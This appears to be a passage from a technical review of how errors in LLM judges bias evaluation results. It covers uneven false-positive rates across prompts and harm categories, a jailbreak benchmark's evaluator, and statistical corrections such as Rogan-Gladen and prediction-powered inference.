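Crayton's study of invented films, cities and scientists, whose two audits were mentioned earlier, tested whether pressuring a model makes it more likely to invent facts. Six models answered 180 questions under six prompt conditions. The scorer applied fixed rules to clear responses and sent ambiguous ones to an LLM judge.

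The balanced audit contained 48 responses from each condition. The scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916, but its errors were unevenly spread across conditions. In the table, net error is false positives minus misses, as a share of the condition's 48 responses.

| Condition | False positives / reference negatives | False-positive rate | 95% interval | Misses | Net error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
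| Spontaneous | 7 / 21 | 33.3% | 17% to 55% | 0 | +14.6 |
| Confidence | 5 / 28 | 17.9% | 8% to 36% | 0 | +10.4 |
| Existence | 3 / 32 | 9.4% | 3% to 24% | 1 | +4.2 |
| Authority | 1 / 20 | 5.0% | 1% to 24% | 0 | +2.1 |
| Neutral | 1 / 25 | 4.0% | 1% to 20% | 0 | +2.1 |
| Soft cue | 1 / 38 | 2.6% | 0.5% to 13% | 3 | −4.2 |

These differences could still be due to chance. Crayton's overall test for unequal false-positive rates was not significant (p = 0.11), and neither was the largest of the 15 pairwise differences after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16). The result is borderline, though, since Fisher's exact test on the two most extreme counts, 7 of 21 and 1 of 38, gives a p-value of about 0.002, or 0.03 after multiplying by 15. That test ignores that some questions appear more than once, so Crayton's more cautious analysis is preferable.

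The stronger evidence comes from a second audit, which compared four follow-up prompts on identical cases. For each of 300 combinations of model and question, the model received each prompt as a follow-up to the same earlier response. The Neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider, and the Certainty-only prompt expressed confidence in its knowledge. The Confidence prompt expressed the same confidence, but also stated that the invented thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The fourth prompt told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. Two other language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 responses.

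| Difference in unsupported claims, in points | Scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 | Scorer minus Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence minus assumed existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

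A study using only the scorer would have reported that expressing confidence in a model's knowledge raises invention by 9.3 points. On the same responses, Mistral's labels give an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind that estimate would eliminate this increase. The effect may still exist, since the interval extends to 7.8 points, but the scorer's figure is not good evidence for it. The other two differences had the same direction under Mistral's labels as under the scorer.

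These results depend on using language models as the reference. The two raters disagreed on only 4.75% of the responses, but they could share mistakes that people would notice. The audit therefore shows that the gap between the scorer and another automatic rater varies with the prompt, but it can't show which of them is closer to human judgement.

Crayton also tried to correct the scorer's rates for Confidence and Neutral, using the recall and specificity from the balanced audit. The difference fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. That interval is too wide to be useful, because the correction relied on only 48 labelled responses per condition. Labelling all 600 matched responses gave an interval less than a third as wide.

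A separate problem was that the Existence prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so a made-up detail could be following instructions under that prompt but a mistake under another. Comparing the two prompts therefore wouldn't measure pressure, even if every label were correct.

### An evaluator with high error rates

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. Their evaluator, a group of LLM judges, missed 16.4% of the violating responses in a human-labelled set and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had chosen it to keep misses low, accepting more false alarms. The labelled set contained 859 responses to attacks based on 15 requests. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, and one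 person labelled the rest.

The evaluator's 37.9% false-positive rate can't apply to the benchmark itself. An evaluator that flagged 37.9% of safe responses, and a larger share of violating ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses. The benchmark's overall rates were 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% for jailbreaks, so the evaluator's false-positive rate on the jailbreak responses was at most 18.7%. Perhaps the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Either way, the published error rates can't be used to correct the published results.

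Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute violation rates as precise. They grade each model by dividing its violation rate by that of a fixed reference model. Because the same evaluator scores both, they expect the division to cancel part of the error that all models share. They add that errors may also vary with the attack, hazard, model and condition, and that the division may not cancel this variation.

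Even if an evaluator has the same error rates on two models, its errors don't fully cancel in the ratio of their violation rates. Missed violations cancel, because a recall of 0.836 multiplies both rates by the same number, but false positives add to both rates and push the ratio towards 1. If the true rates are 10% for the reference model and 40% for a second model, and the evaluator also wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, the measured rates are 17.4% and 39.4%. The ratio is then 2.3 instead of 4, which would raise the second model from "Poor" to "Fair" under the benchmark's grading rules.

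Comparing hazards is harder still, because a reference model doesn't show whether the evaluator is stricter about one hazard than another. Without jailbreaks, the measured violation rate across eight models and 24 requests per hazard was 1.6% for violent crime (3 of 192 responses) and 20.3% for sexual content (39 of 192). Even if the models had broken no rules on either topic, an evaluator with a false-positive rate about 19 points higher for sexual content would produce the same difference. Maple and colleagues publish no error rates by hazard, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

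The standard also differs between hazards. For child sexual exploitation, it has no exception for fiction or presumption of good intentions, so content can count as a violation even if similar content is acceptable under other hazards. This policy is reasonable, but it means a higher violation rate for that hazard wouldn't necessarily show weaker safeguards.

Unequal errors could also affect the comparison between plain requests and jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks make the model reply in code or an unusual format, which is harder to grade. Three models had lower measured violation rates with jailbreaks than with plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have failed to understand disguised replies, but also that the models may have recognised the attack or been unable to follow the rewritten request.

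### Judges that agree on violence but not on financial advice

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess GPT-4o-Mini's responses to two categories of requests. The first had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the second had 56 requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The table shows agreement among the judges on the English responses.

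| Question for the judge | Alpha, violence | Raw agreement, violence | Alpha, regulated advice | Raw agreement, regulated advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 | 92% | −0.04 | 74% |
| Does the model refuse? | 0.90 | 95% | 0.40 | 99.8% |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.78 | 90% | 0.19 | 90% |
| Does it respond to cultural cues? | 0.03 | 54% | 0.19 | 85% |

Some of these differences come from how alpha is calculated. The judges agreed about helpfulness equally often in both categories, but alpha was much lower for advice because nearly all the advice labels were the same. For safety, both alpha and raw agreement were lower for advice, so the judges did disagree more in that category.

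A single judge could account for most of that disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other five judges mostly called it safe. If those five had agreed with each other perfectly, raw agreement of 74% would mean Haiku differed from them on about 79% of the responses. With Haiku as the judge, a study would report that GPT-4o-Mini is often unsafe when it gives regulated advice, but with one of the others it would report that this is rare.

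Without human labels, Vishnubhotla and colleagues can't say which judge is right, and the disagreement may be about policy more than about the facts of any response. Their result does show that a judge that looks reliable on violent content needs a separate check before it is used to grade financial advice. A judge also needs a separate check in each language. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a response safe in English but called the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, although the English version lacked the same warning.

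### Testing whether the grader explains a difference

A team can begin by calculating how large an error gap would explain its finding, which requires no new labels. If two categories have the same true rate and the same recall, the whole measured difference comes from false positives:

false-positive gap needed = measured difference / (1 − prevalence)

For the billing and legal answers, if recall were equal, the false-positive rates would have to differ by 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, or 15 points, to produce the measured difference. If the false-positive rates were equal instead, the recall gap would have to be the measured difference divided by prevalence, 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60, or 60 points. A 15-point gap is quite believable for an LLM judge, and a 60-point gap is much less so. The team should therefore check false positives first. This is even more important for rare properties, because at 2% prevalence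 no recall gap could create a difference of more than two points.

The team doesn't know the true prevalence, but it can try several values. For any prevalence between 0 and 30%, the needed gap is between 12 and 17 points.

The next step is to have people label responses within each category. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates a and b at the usual 5% significance level, each category needs about

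negatives = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Distinguishing rates of 0.05 and 0.20 takes 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 73 human-labelled negatives per category. At 20% prevalence, the team would need to label about 92 random responses per category to find that many negatives. Distinguishing 0.05 from 0.10 would take about 430 negatives per category. Detecting a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.65 takes about 136 positives per category, and finding them would require labelling about 680 random responses.

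Many published checks are far smaller. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, compared items by their source language. Accuracy differed by at most 3.5 points between groups, but the largest gap in false-positive rates was 8 points, based on 2 errors among 12 safe items in one group and 4 among 46 in another. The gap was not statistically significant, and a simulation in the paper estimated about an 11% chance of detecting a difference that large. A non-significant result from so little data provides almost no evidence about whether the error rates are equal.

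Crayton calculates that about 20 negatives per condition would be enough to detect the largest gap in the balanced audit. This is optimistic for planning, because the largest of 15 observed gaps probably overstates the true gap. With 20 negatives per category, a team would detect a difference between rates of 0.05 and 0.20 only about 30% of the time.

The team learns more by comparing a confidence interval for the error gap with the gap needed to explain the finding. Suppose people label 100 answers on each topic as negative, and the judge wrongly flags 5 of the billing answers and 8 of the legal ones. The interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 10 points. This rules out the 15-point gap needed to explain the whole difference, though it doesn't show that the error rates are equal. At 20% prevalence, a 10-point gap would account for 8 of the 12 points, so the team could report that law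 is probably worse but not by how much.

When possible, matched items give a more sensitive test. The annotators label the same questions under both prompts, or the same tasks for both models, and the team compares the human difference with the grader's, as Crayton did. Hazards and topics have no natural pairs, but a team can construct some by changing one feature of a response. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) gave graders the same student answers in standard English and in second-language English, with instructions to ignore grammar. It used McNemar's test, which uses only the answers whose verdict changes between versions to test whether the changes go mostly one way. No grader rejected a correct answer in standard English. The most affected grader rejected only two of the 40 correct second-language answers (5%), and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.5.

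Matching can also show why error rates differ. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the comparison used the same sentence templates for every group, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Eight of the 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. So most of the gap came from the mix of items. The classifier still inflates the measured rate wherever such items are common, so a team that wants to know how far off its published rates are should measure errors on the actual mix.

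Testing more pairs of categories also produces more false differences. Eleven hazard categories form 55 pairs. If every pair had equal error rates and the team tested each at the 5% level, it would find two or three false differences on average. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It protects against false findings but requires more labels. With ten categories and the strictest correction for all 45 pairs, the 73 negatives needed per category rise to about 155. A team can avoid much of this extra labeling by deciding beforehand which two or three differences it will report and testing only those. The same correction should apply to the category results, since the largest difference among 55 pairs is likely to be partly luck even with a perfect grader.

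### When shared errors cancel

A common reply is that the same grader scored everything, so its mistakes affect both sides equally. This is often good enough for ranking models. The three graders that Huang and colleagues tried ranked models almost identically. In Li's study of 35 coding agents, each judge's ranking was close to the ranking from the tests (Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79), despite the huge variation in false-positive rates. The agents' true success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, and with differences that large, the ranking usually stays about the same even if the grader makes more mistakes on some agents than on others.

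The reply is weaker for small differences. Li also compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions, using three judges on each pair. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive. No judge found a significant decline where the tests found a significant improvement, but the 8 results would have made some developers more confident than the evidence justified.

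Shared errors cancel in a difference only if recall and the false-positive rate are about the same on both sides. This is most plausible when the outputs answer the same questions in a similar style and length, for example when a team compares two settings of one model. It is less plausible for categories, because the subject matter changes. A judge that confuses discussion of violence with encouragement of it will make that mistake mostly in the categories that mention violence, even if the same judge grades every category.

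Combining several judges helps only if their errors are in different directions. On the retail customer-service tasks, three judges overstated Claude's lead and the fourth reversed it. Requiring three of the four to accept a conversation brought the measured difference within half a point of the true one. On the coding tasks, the judges tended to make the same mistakes, and their majority vote was off by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for a single judge.

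## Whether statistical correction works

The share of responses that a grader flags depends on the share that should be flagged and on the grader's error rates. A team that knows the flagged share and has estimated the error rates can therefore calculate the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and there are now newer alternatives. All of these methods need human labels, so a correction is only worth using if it gives a better estimate than those labels alone.

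### The Rogan-Gladen correction

corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. In the running example, the judge flagged 24% of 2,000 responses, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so the corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.20. This removes the four-point error, but it makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

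[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the share flagged among n graded responses, θ is the corrected rate, r is the recall measured on m₁ positives, and s is the specificity measured on m₀ negatives. In the example, the margin of error is about 7 points. Most of it comes from the validation sample, so even if the judge graded a million responses, the margin would still be 6.4 points.

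The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 20% with a margin of 5.5 points, so the team would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the validation sample only to estimate error rates and discards the 20% positive rate in that random sample.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the correction lowers a raw match rate of 5% to 2.1% and one of 8% to 5.7%, but leaves 20% at 20%. The two lower rates came from pairs that included a human reviewer, and the 20% rate came from pairs of AI reviewers. The correction therefore makes the contrast between those pairs considerably larger, though it didn't change the paper's conclusions.

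To compute a confidence interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, which guards against overconfidence in small samples. The interval in the running example is about 13% to 27%. In their simulations with 200 validation labels, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

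One of their planning examples is too optimistic. They say that if a judge with recall 0.9 and specificity 0.7 passes 30% of responses, about 200 validation labels, split equally between the classes, will give an interval narrower than 10 points. Their own formula gives an interval from 0 to 13%, and narrowing it to under 10 points takes about 360 labels. The example is also odd because a judge with that specificity would pass 30% of responses even if all of them were wrong.

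They also propose dividing the labels unequally between positives and negatives:

negatives / positives ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − recall)]

In the running example, the rule gives 138 negatives and 62 positives, for a margin of 6.9 points, compared with 7.6 for an equal split. But a random sample of 200, with 160 negatives and 40 positives, also gives 6.9. The rule is more useful for a team that already has labelled responses, since a team without them can't tell which responses are positive before labelling them.

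With more than two labels, the correction works by inverting the confusion matrix. In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers with six possible grades, the judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. But six labels require estimating 30 error rates instead of two, and a random sample of 200 papers would contain only about ten from each of the rarest grades.

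### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the information that the Rogan-Gladen correction discards. In the running example it works as follows:

1. Calculate the judge's rate on the 1,800 responses that people haven't labelled, here 24%.
2. On the 200 validation responses, subtract the judge's rate from the human rate: 20% − 24% = −4 points.
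3. Add the two: 24% − 4 points = 20%.

The result is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the validation sample is random. A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − judge's rate on the validation sample)

If the judge had flagged 28% of the other 1,800 responses but only 24% of the validation sample, the sample would by chance have contained too few flagged responses, and so probably too few positives. People marked 67% of flagged responses positive and 5% of unflagged ones, so each missing flagged response represents about 0.61 missing positives. The best weight is this difference multiplied by the unlabelled share of all responses, or 0.61 × 0.9 = 0.55. PPI++ would multiply the four-point gap between the flag rates by this weight, raising the estimate from 20%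 to 22.2%.

Ordinary PPI uses a weight of 1. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction is the same formula with a weight of 1/J, which is 1.43 here. The table compares the methods. Its margins are for the original example, in which the judge flags 24% throughout.

| Method | Weight | Margin of error, in points | Estimate if the judge flagged 28% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.5 | 20.0% |
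| PPI++ | 0.55 | 4.3 | 22.2% |
| PPI | 1 | 5.2 | 24.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.43 | 7.0 | 25.7% |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 326 would alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. PPI uses a weight of 1, while Rogan-Gladen uses 1/J, which is above 1 for any judge that beats chance but is imperfect. The best weight is a difference between two probabilities, reduced slightly, so it can't be above 1. PPI's weight is therefore always closer to the best one.

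Chen and colleagues also show that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a simpler calculation. The team multiplies the flagged share by the positive rate among flagged responses, does the same for unflagged responses, and adds the results: 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.20. No method can do better in large samples without further assumptions.

### Choosing how many labels of each kind to collect

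Kim uses the same idea to plan a study in two stages. The judge rates all N responses, and people then rate a random subsample of n. Because the team sets the chance that each response goes to a person, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Suppose the study should be as precise as one with n* human ratings and no judge. Kim's variance formula then gives

1/n = 1/N + (1/n* − 1/N) / (1 − R²)

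R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. For yes-or-no labels, it is the square of phi.

In Kim's worked design, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, the study needs 65 human ratings. With 100 human ratings, it needs only 400 judge ratings. Adding judge ratings helps less and less, because the number of human ratings needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this design.

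An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for many graders, since it corresponds to a phi of 0.84. In the running example, phi is 0.66 and R² is 0.43, so matching the precision of 200 human labels would take 119 human labels instead of 65. The team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the study will be too small.

Kim also considers having people rate more responses in categories where the judge is weaker. With 500 responses in a category where R² is 0.8 and 500 in one where it is 0.3, the most efficient design uses 33 human ratings in the first and 61 in the second, 94 in total. A uniform sampling rate would need about 101, so the reduction is modest. The largest reduction in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, with an R² of 0.8 in one category and 0.1 in the other. A poor split can require many more ratings, however. Using 150 in the first category and 45 in the second, 195 in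 total, gives no more precision than the 94.

### How many human labels a grader can save

With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction phi squared. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number by more than half.

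For yes-or-no grading, this condition means that the judge is right no more often than the model. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 95% accurate, so both make the same number of mistakes. Even in the best case, where the judge catches every wrong answer, half of the answers it rejects are correct, and phi squared is about 0.47.

The limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so a better judge is still subject to it when grading a model that is better still. A judge that is 90% accurate can in principle save more than half of the labels on a model that is right 60% of the time, but not on one that is right 95% of the time. A judge with a reference answer or a detailed rubric may be more accurate than the model it grades, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one.

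The next table shows the phi-squared limit for graders described in earlier sections. The values for HealthBench and for the rules on chatbot intimacy are approximate, because they come from macro-F1 and kappa.

| Grader | Phi | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy grader | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4o with criteria, for harmful responses | 0.81 | 66% |
| Judge in the running example | 0.66 | 43% |
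| Claude Opus 4.6, for rules on chatbot intimacy | 0.65 | 42% |
| Judge of Java merge conflicts | 0.64 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 on HealthBench | 0.42 | 17% |

Only two of these graders could save more than half, and the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved doesn't apply to either. The sycophancy grader was right on 92% of responses, and 56% of the responses were free of sycophancy. GPT-4o was right on 98%, and 95% of the responses were harmless. The other four show that a judge can save less than half even if it is more accurate than the model it grades, as the judge in the running example is (88% against 80%).

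The same threshold applies to the Rogan-Gladen correction on a random validation sample. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to beat human labels alone when judge labels are unlimited. It amounts to a phi above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

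Real savings can be well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues found this in their own experiments, and comparisons between similar models are especially difficult. Li combined judge verdicts with 80 labelled tasks to compare successive versions of coding agents. This narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, the equivalent of about nine extra labelled tasks. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few real differences for the judge to detect. If the judge's errors are independent of the agent version, Li shows that

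gain for a difference = gain for a single rate × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

where the gain is the proportional increase in the effective number of labels, r is the correlation between the two versions' true outcomes and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.6 and rₑ is 0.2, a judge that adds 60% to the effective number of labels for one version's success rate adds only 30% for the difference.

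### Correcting one model with another model's labels

Labelling a separate validation sample for every model is expensive, so teams may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the true labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and the judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter. A third of the questions (239 in biology) formed the validation sample.

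The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Mistral Large was the judge, and the shared correction used validation labels from Qwen only.

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
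| Rogan-Gladen, separate samples, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| PPI++, separate samples, twice the labels | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |

On biology, the shared correction made a result with the wrong sign much worse. Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so it passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. The correction assumed that Mistral also recognised 98.8% of Gemma's correct answers, and therefore treated Gemma's low pass rate as a sign of low accuracy. It then divided the 12.7-point gap by Qwen's J of 0.38. Fiedler gives the resulting bias in a model's corrected rate as

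bias = [accuracy × recall gap − (1 − accuracy) × specificity gap] / J

Each gap is the value for the model being corrected minus the value for the model that supplied the labels, and J is the value for the model that supplied the labels. For Gemma this is about −46 points, which accounts for most of the difference between its corrected accuracy of 24% and its true accuracy of 77%. When used as a judge, Gemma 4 31B made the same kind of mistake, with a raw difference of −11.5 points and a shared correction of −21.8.

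Using separate samples with the Rogan-Gladen correction avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was over 100 points wide. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the difference by about 10 points. Fiedler treats this overestimate as one of the problems caused by a poor judge. A poor judge seems unlikely to be the main cause, because when J is close to zero, PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight and the estimate comes mostly from the human labels.

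The validation questions are a more likely cause, since both judges led to almost the same overshoot. When the Rogan-Gladen correction used Qwen's own labels on Qwen's own answers, it put Qwen's accuracy at 57.7%, with an interval of 38.1% to 70.0%, but the true figure on the test questions was 71.8%. That calculation transferred no labels between models, so the validation and test questions seem to have differed, perhaps by chance. A correction based on human labels alone would probably have overshot too.

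Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. On biology, the difference was −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13), a clear warning. On mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, so a test would not have found a significant difference. Yet the shared correction gave a confident estimate of −8.9 points for two models that were practically tied. The check also needs labeled outputs from both models, and a team that has those can use PPI++ with a separate sample for each model instead of a shared correction.

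A raw comparison can be more accurate than a corrected one. On law questions, Mistral overrated both models by similar amounts, so the raw difference of +2.5 points was very close to the true difference of +2.6. The shared correction changed it to +12.6, with an interval wide enough to include the true difference. PPI++ gave +1.1.

These are small models, and judges with a J as low as 0.09 are far worse than most teams would accept. But Li found the same problem with newer judges and coding agents. Estimates of the difference between successive agent versions were off by an average of 3.8 points with raw judge verdicts, and by 19.5 points when Li corrected the new version's rate using the judge's error rates on the old version. Part of the increase is sampling noise, because dividing by J magnifies noise even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

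### What has to stay the same

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction partly because it tolerates differences between the validation sample and the responses under evaluation. They and Fiedler are describing different changes, which is why their claims seem to conflict. The next table shows what would happen if the team in the running example reused its old validation sample after one feature of the responses changed.

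| Change since the validation sample | True rate | Raw | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rises from 20% to 40% | 40% | 38% | 40% | 34% | 28% |
| False-positive rate rises from 10% to 20% | 20% | 32% | 31% | 28% | 24% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires recall and specificity to be the same in the validation sample and the evaluated responses, but prevalence can differ. PPI and PPI++ require prevalence to match as well. In the first row, PPI++ handles a real increase in positives as sampling error, so the increase has little effect on its estimate. In the second row, it does best only because its estimate stays close to the old human rate, which is still correct. Lee and colleagues found the first row's pattern when they simulated responses with a true rate of 50% and validation samples with rates from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two rates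 differed, but the Rogan-Gladen correction was not.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a method that learns a curve from judge scores to reference labels and applies it to new responses. The method assumes that a given score predicts the same reference label, on average, in the new responses. A change in the proportion of good responses can break that assumption even if the judge's error rates stay the same, because a response with a given score is more likely to be good when good responses are more common.

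They address the transfer problem by auditing each new model. People label a small sample of its responses, and the team tests whether the curve's predictions are right on average. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the curve passed for three other configurations but failed for one that the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful, misjudging its average score by 0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the audit can detect a change relative to another language model, which may be easier than detecting one relative to people.

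A small audit can also miss a large error. In the running example, auditing 50 responses gives a margin of error of about 9.5 points on the average difference between human and judge labels, so a new model could pass even if the old correction were wrong by several points. If the audit sample is random, the team can instead use the audit labels directly in PPI++, without assuming that the old correction applies to the new model.

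### When failures are rare

The Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts the grader's false-positive rate, so it fails when that rate is as large as the rate being corrected. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended items missing from a catalogue. On MovieLens, a catalogue of films, the grader's estimates of this rate ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%, and the correction made three of the four estimates negative.

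The published error figures suggest that the corrected rate is negative because of the judge's false positives. The judge seems to have caught all three human-labelled titles that were missing from the catalogue but wrongly rejected one of the 40 that were present, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Correcting for that makes any measured rate below 2.5% negative, however many missing titles people label. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rate to having only three labelled missing titles.

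The estimates of the false-positive rate and recall are both extremely uncertain. One error in 40 is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.4% to 13%. Catching all three titles is compatible with a recall as low as 0.44, so even a positive corrected rate could be less than half the true one. Ravikumar reasonably kept the raw rates as the main result. Showing that the false-positive rate was below 0.5% would take about 600 error-free labels on titles that were in the catalogue.

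Setting negative corrected rates to zero, as analysts usually do, introduces another error. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the correction overestimated prevalence when true prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. Truncation caused most of this bias, which was always below 0.2 percentage points without it. A team that averages corrected rates over several models or categories should therefore use the untruncated values.

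*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a judge that reported no failures on one dataset and concludes that no reweighting can recover the true failure rate. This is right if the judge might be unable to detect those failures at all. Only human labels can establish its recall on them. If they had shown a recall of 0.2, then no flags in 1,000 responses would mean a true failure rate of at most about 1.5%.

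### Bounding the grader's errors

A team that can't estimate the error rates precisely can use a range for each. In the running example, the 95% intervals put recall between 0.65 and 0.90 and the false-positive rate between 0.06 and 0.16. The most extreme combinations give a true rate between 11% and 31%. This range is wider than the Rogan-Gladen interval of 13% to 27% because it assumes that both error rates are at their worst together. This method is more useful when the team has no labels of its own and takes the bounds from another validation study, but the result then depends on those bounds applying to the team's own case.

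*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines limits on the judge's error rates with the team's own labels. The method finds the true rate, recall and false-positive rate that best explain all the human and judge labels together, while keeping the error rates within the limits. These limits are 75% intervals from the validation sample. In the running example, they are about 0.71 to 0.86 for recall and about 0.08 to 0.13 for the false-positive rate. The best-fitting values, 0.80 and 0.10, are already inside, so the estimate stays at 20%. The limits change the result only when the judge's labels on the other responses would push the error rates outside them.

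Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, the limits reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. The experiments used fairly old models, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B. Grouping would probably help less with a grader whose confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy.

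If the limits set on error rates exclude the true rates, they create a bias that more data can't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, this bias depends mainly on the limits for the false-positive rate. With enough human labels, the version without limits becomes more accurate. Their theory covers fixed error rates but not limits estimated from labels that the method reuses, so the evidence for such limits is experimental.

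### When to report human labels alone

PPI++ can't do much worse than human labels alone if the validation sample is random and reasonably large, so the choice to use it usually depends on whether the gain is worth the extra work. With a phi of 0.3, the judge saves at most 9% of the labels. A team with 200 labels could get the same benefit by collecting about 20 more, without running the judge or explaining the correction. With a phi of 0.8, the same 200 labels could give an estimate as precise as one from more than 500 human labels alone.

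Human labels alone are also the better choice when the validation sample has only a few positives or negatives. PPI++ estimates its weight from those few cases, and the usual formulas for its margin of error assume a larger sample. The team should report the rate from the human labels with a Wilson interval. For 40 positives in 200 responses, the interval is 15% to 26%.

A team comparing models or categories should drop the judge's figures if it can't label a random sample from each one. It shouldn't correct the difference using error rates from only one side, because the result can be further from the truth than the raw difference. If the samples are too small to give a useful interval, as in Crayton's correction with 48 labels per condition, the team needs more labels or a less specific claim.

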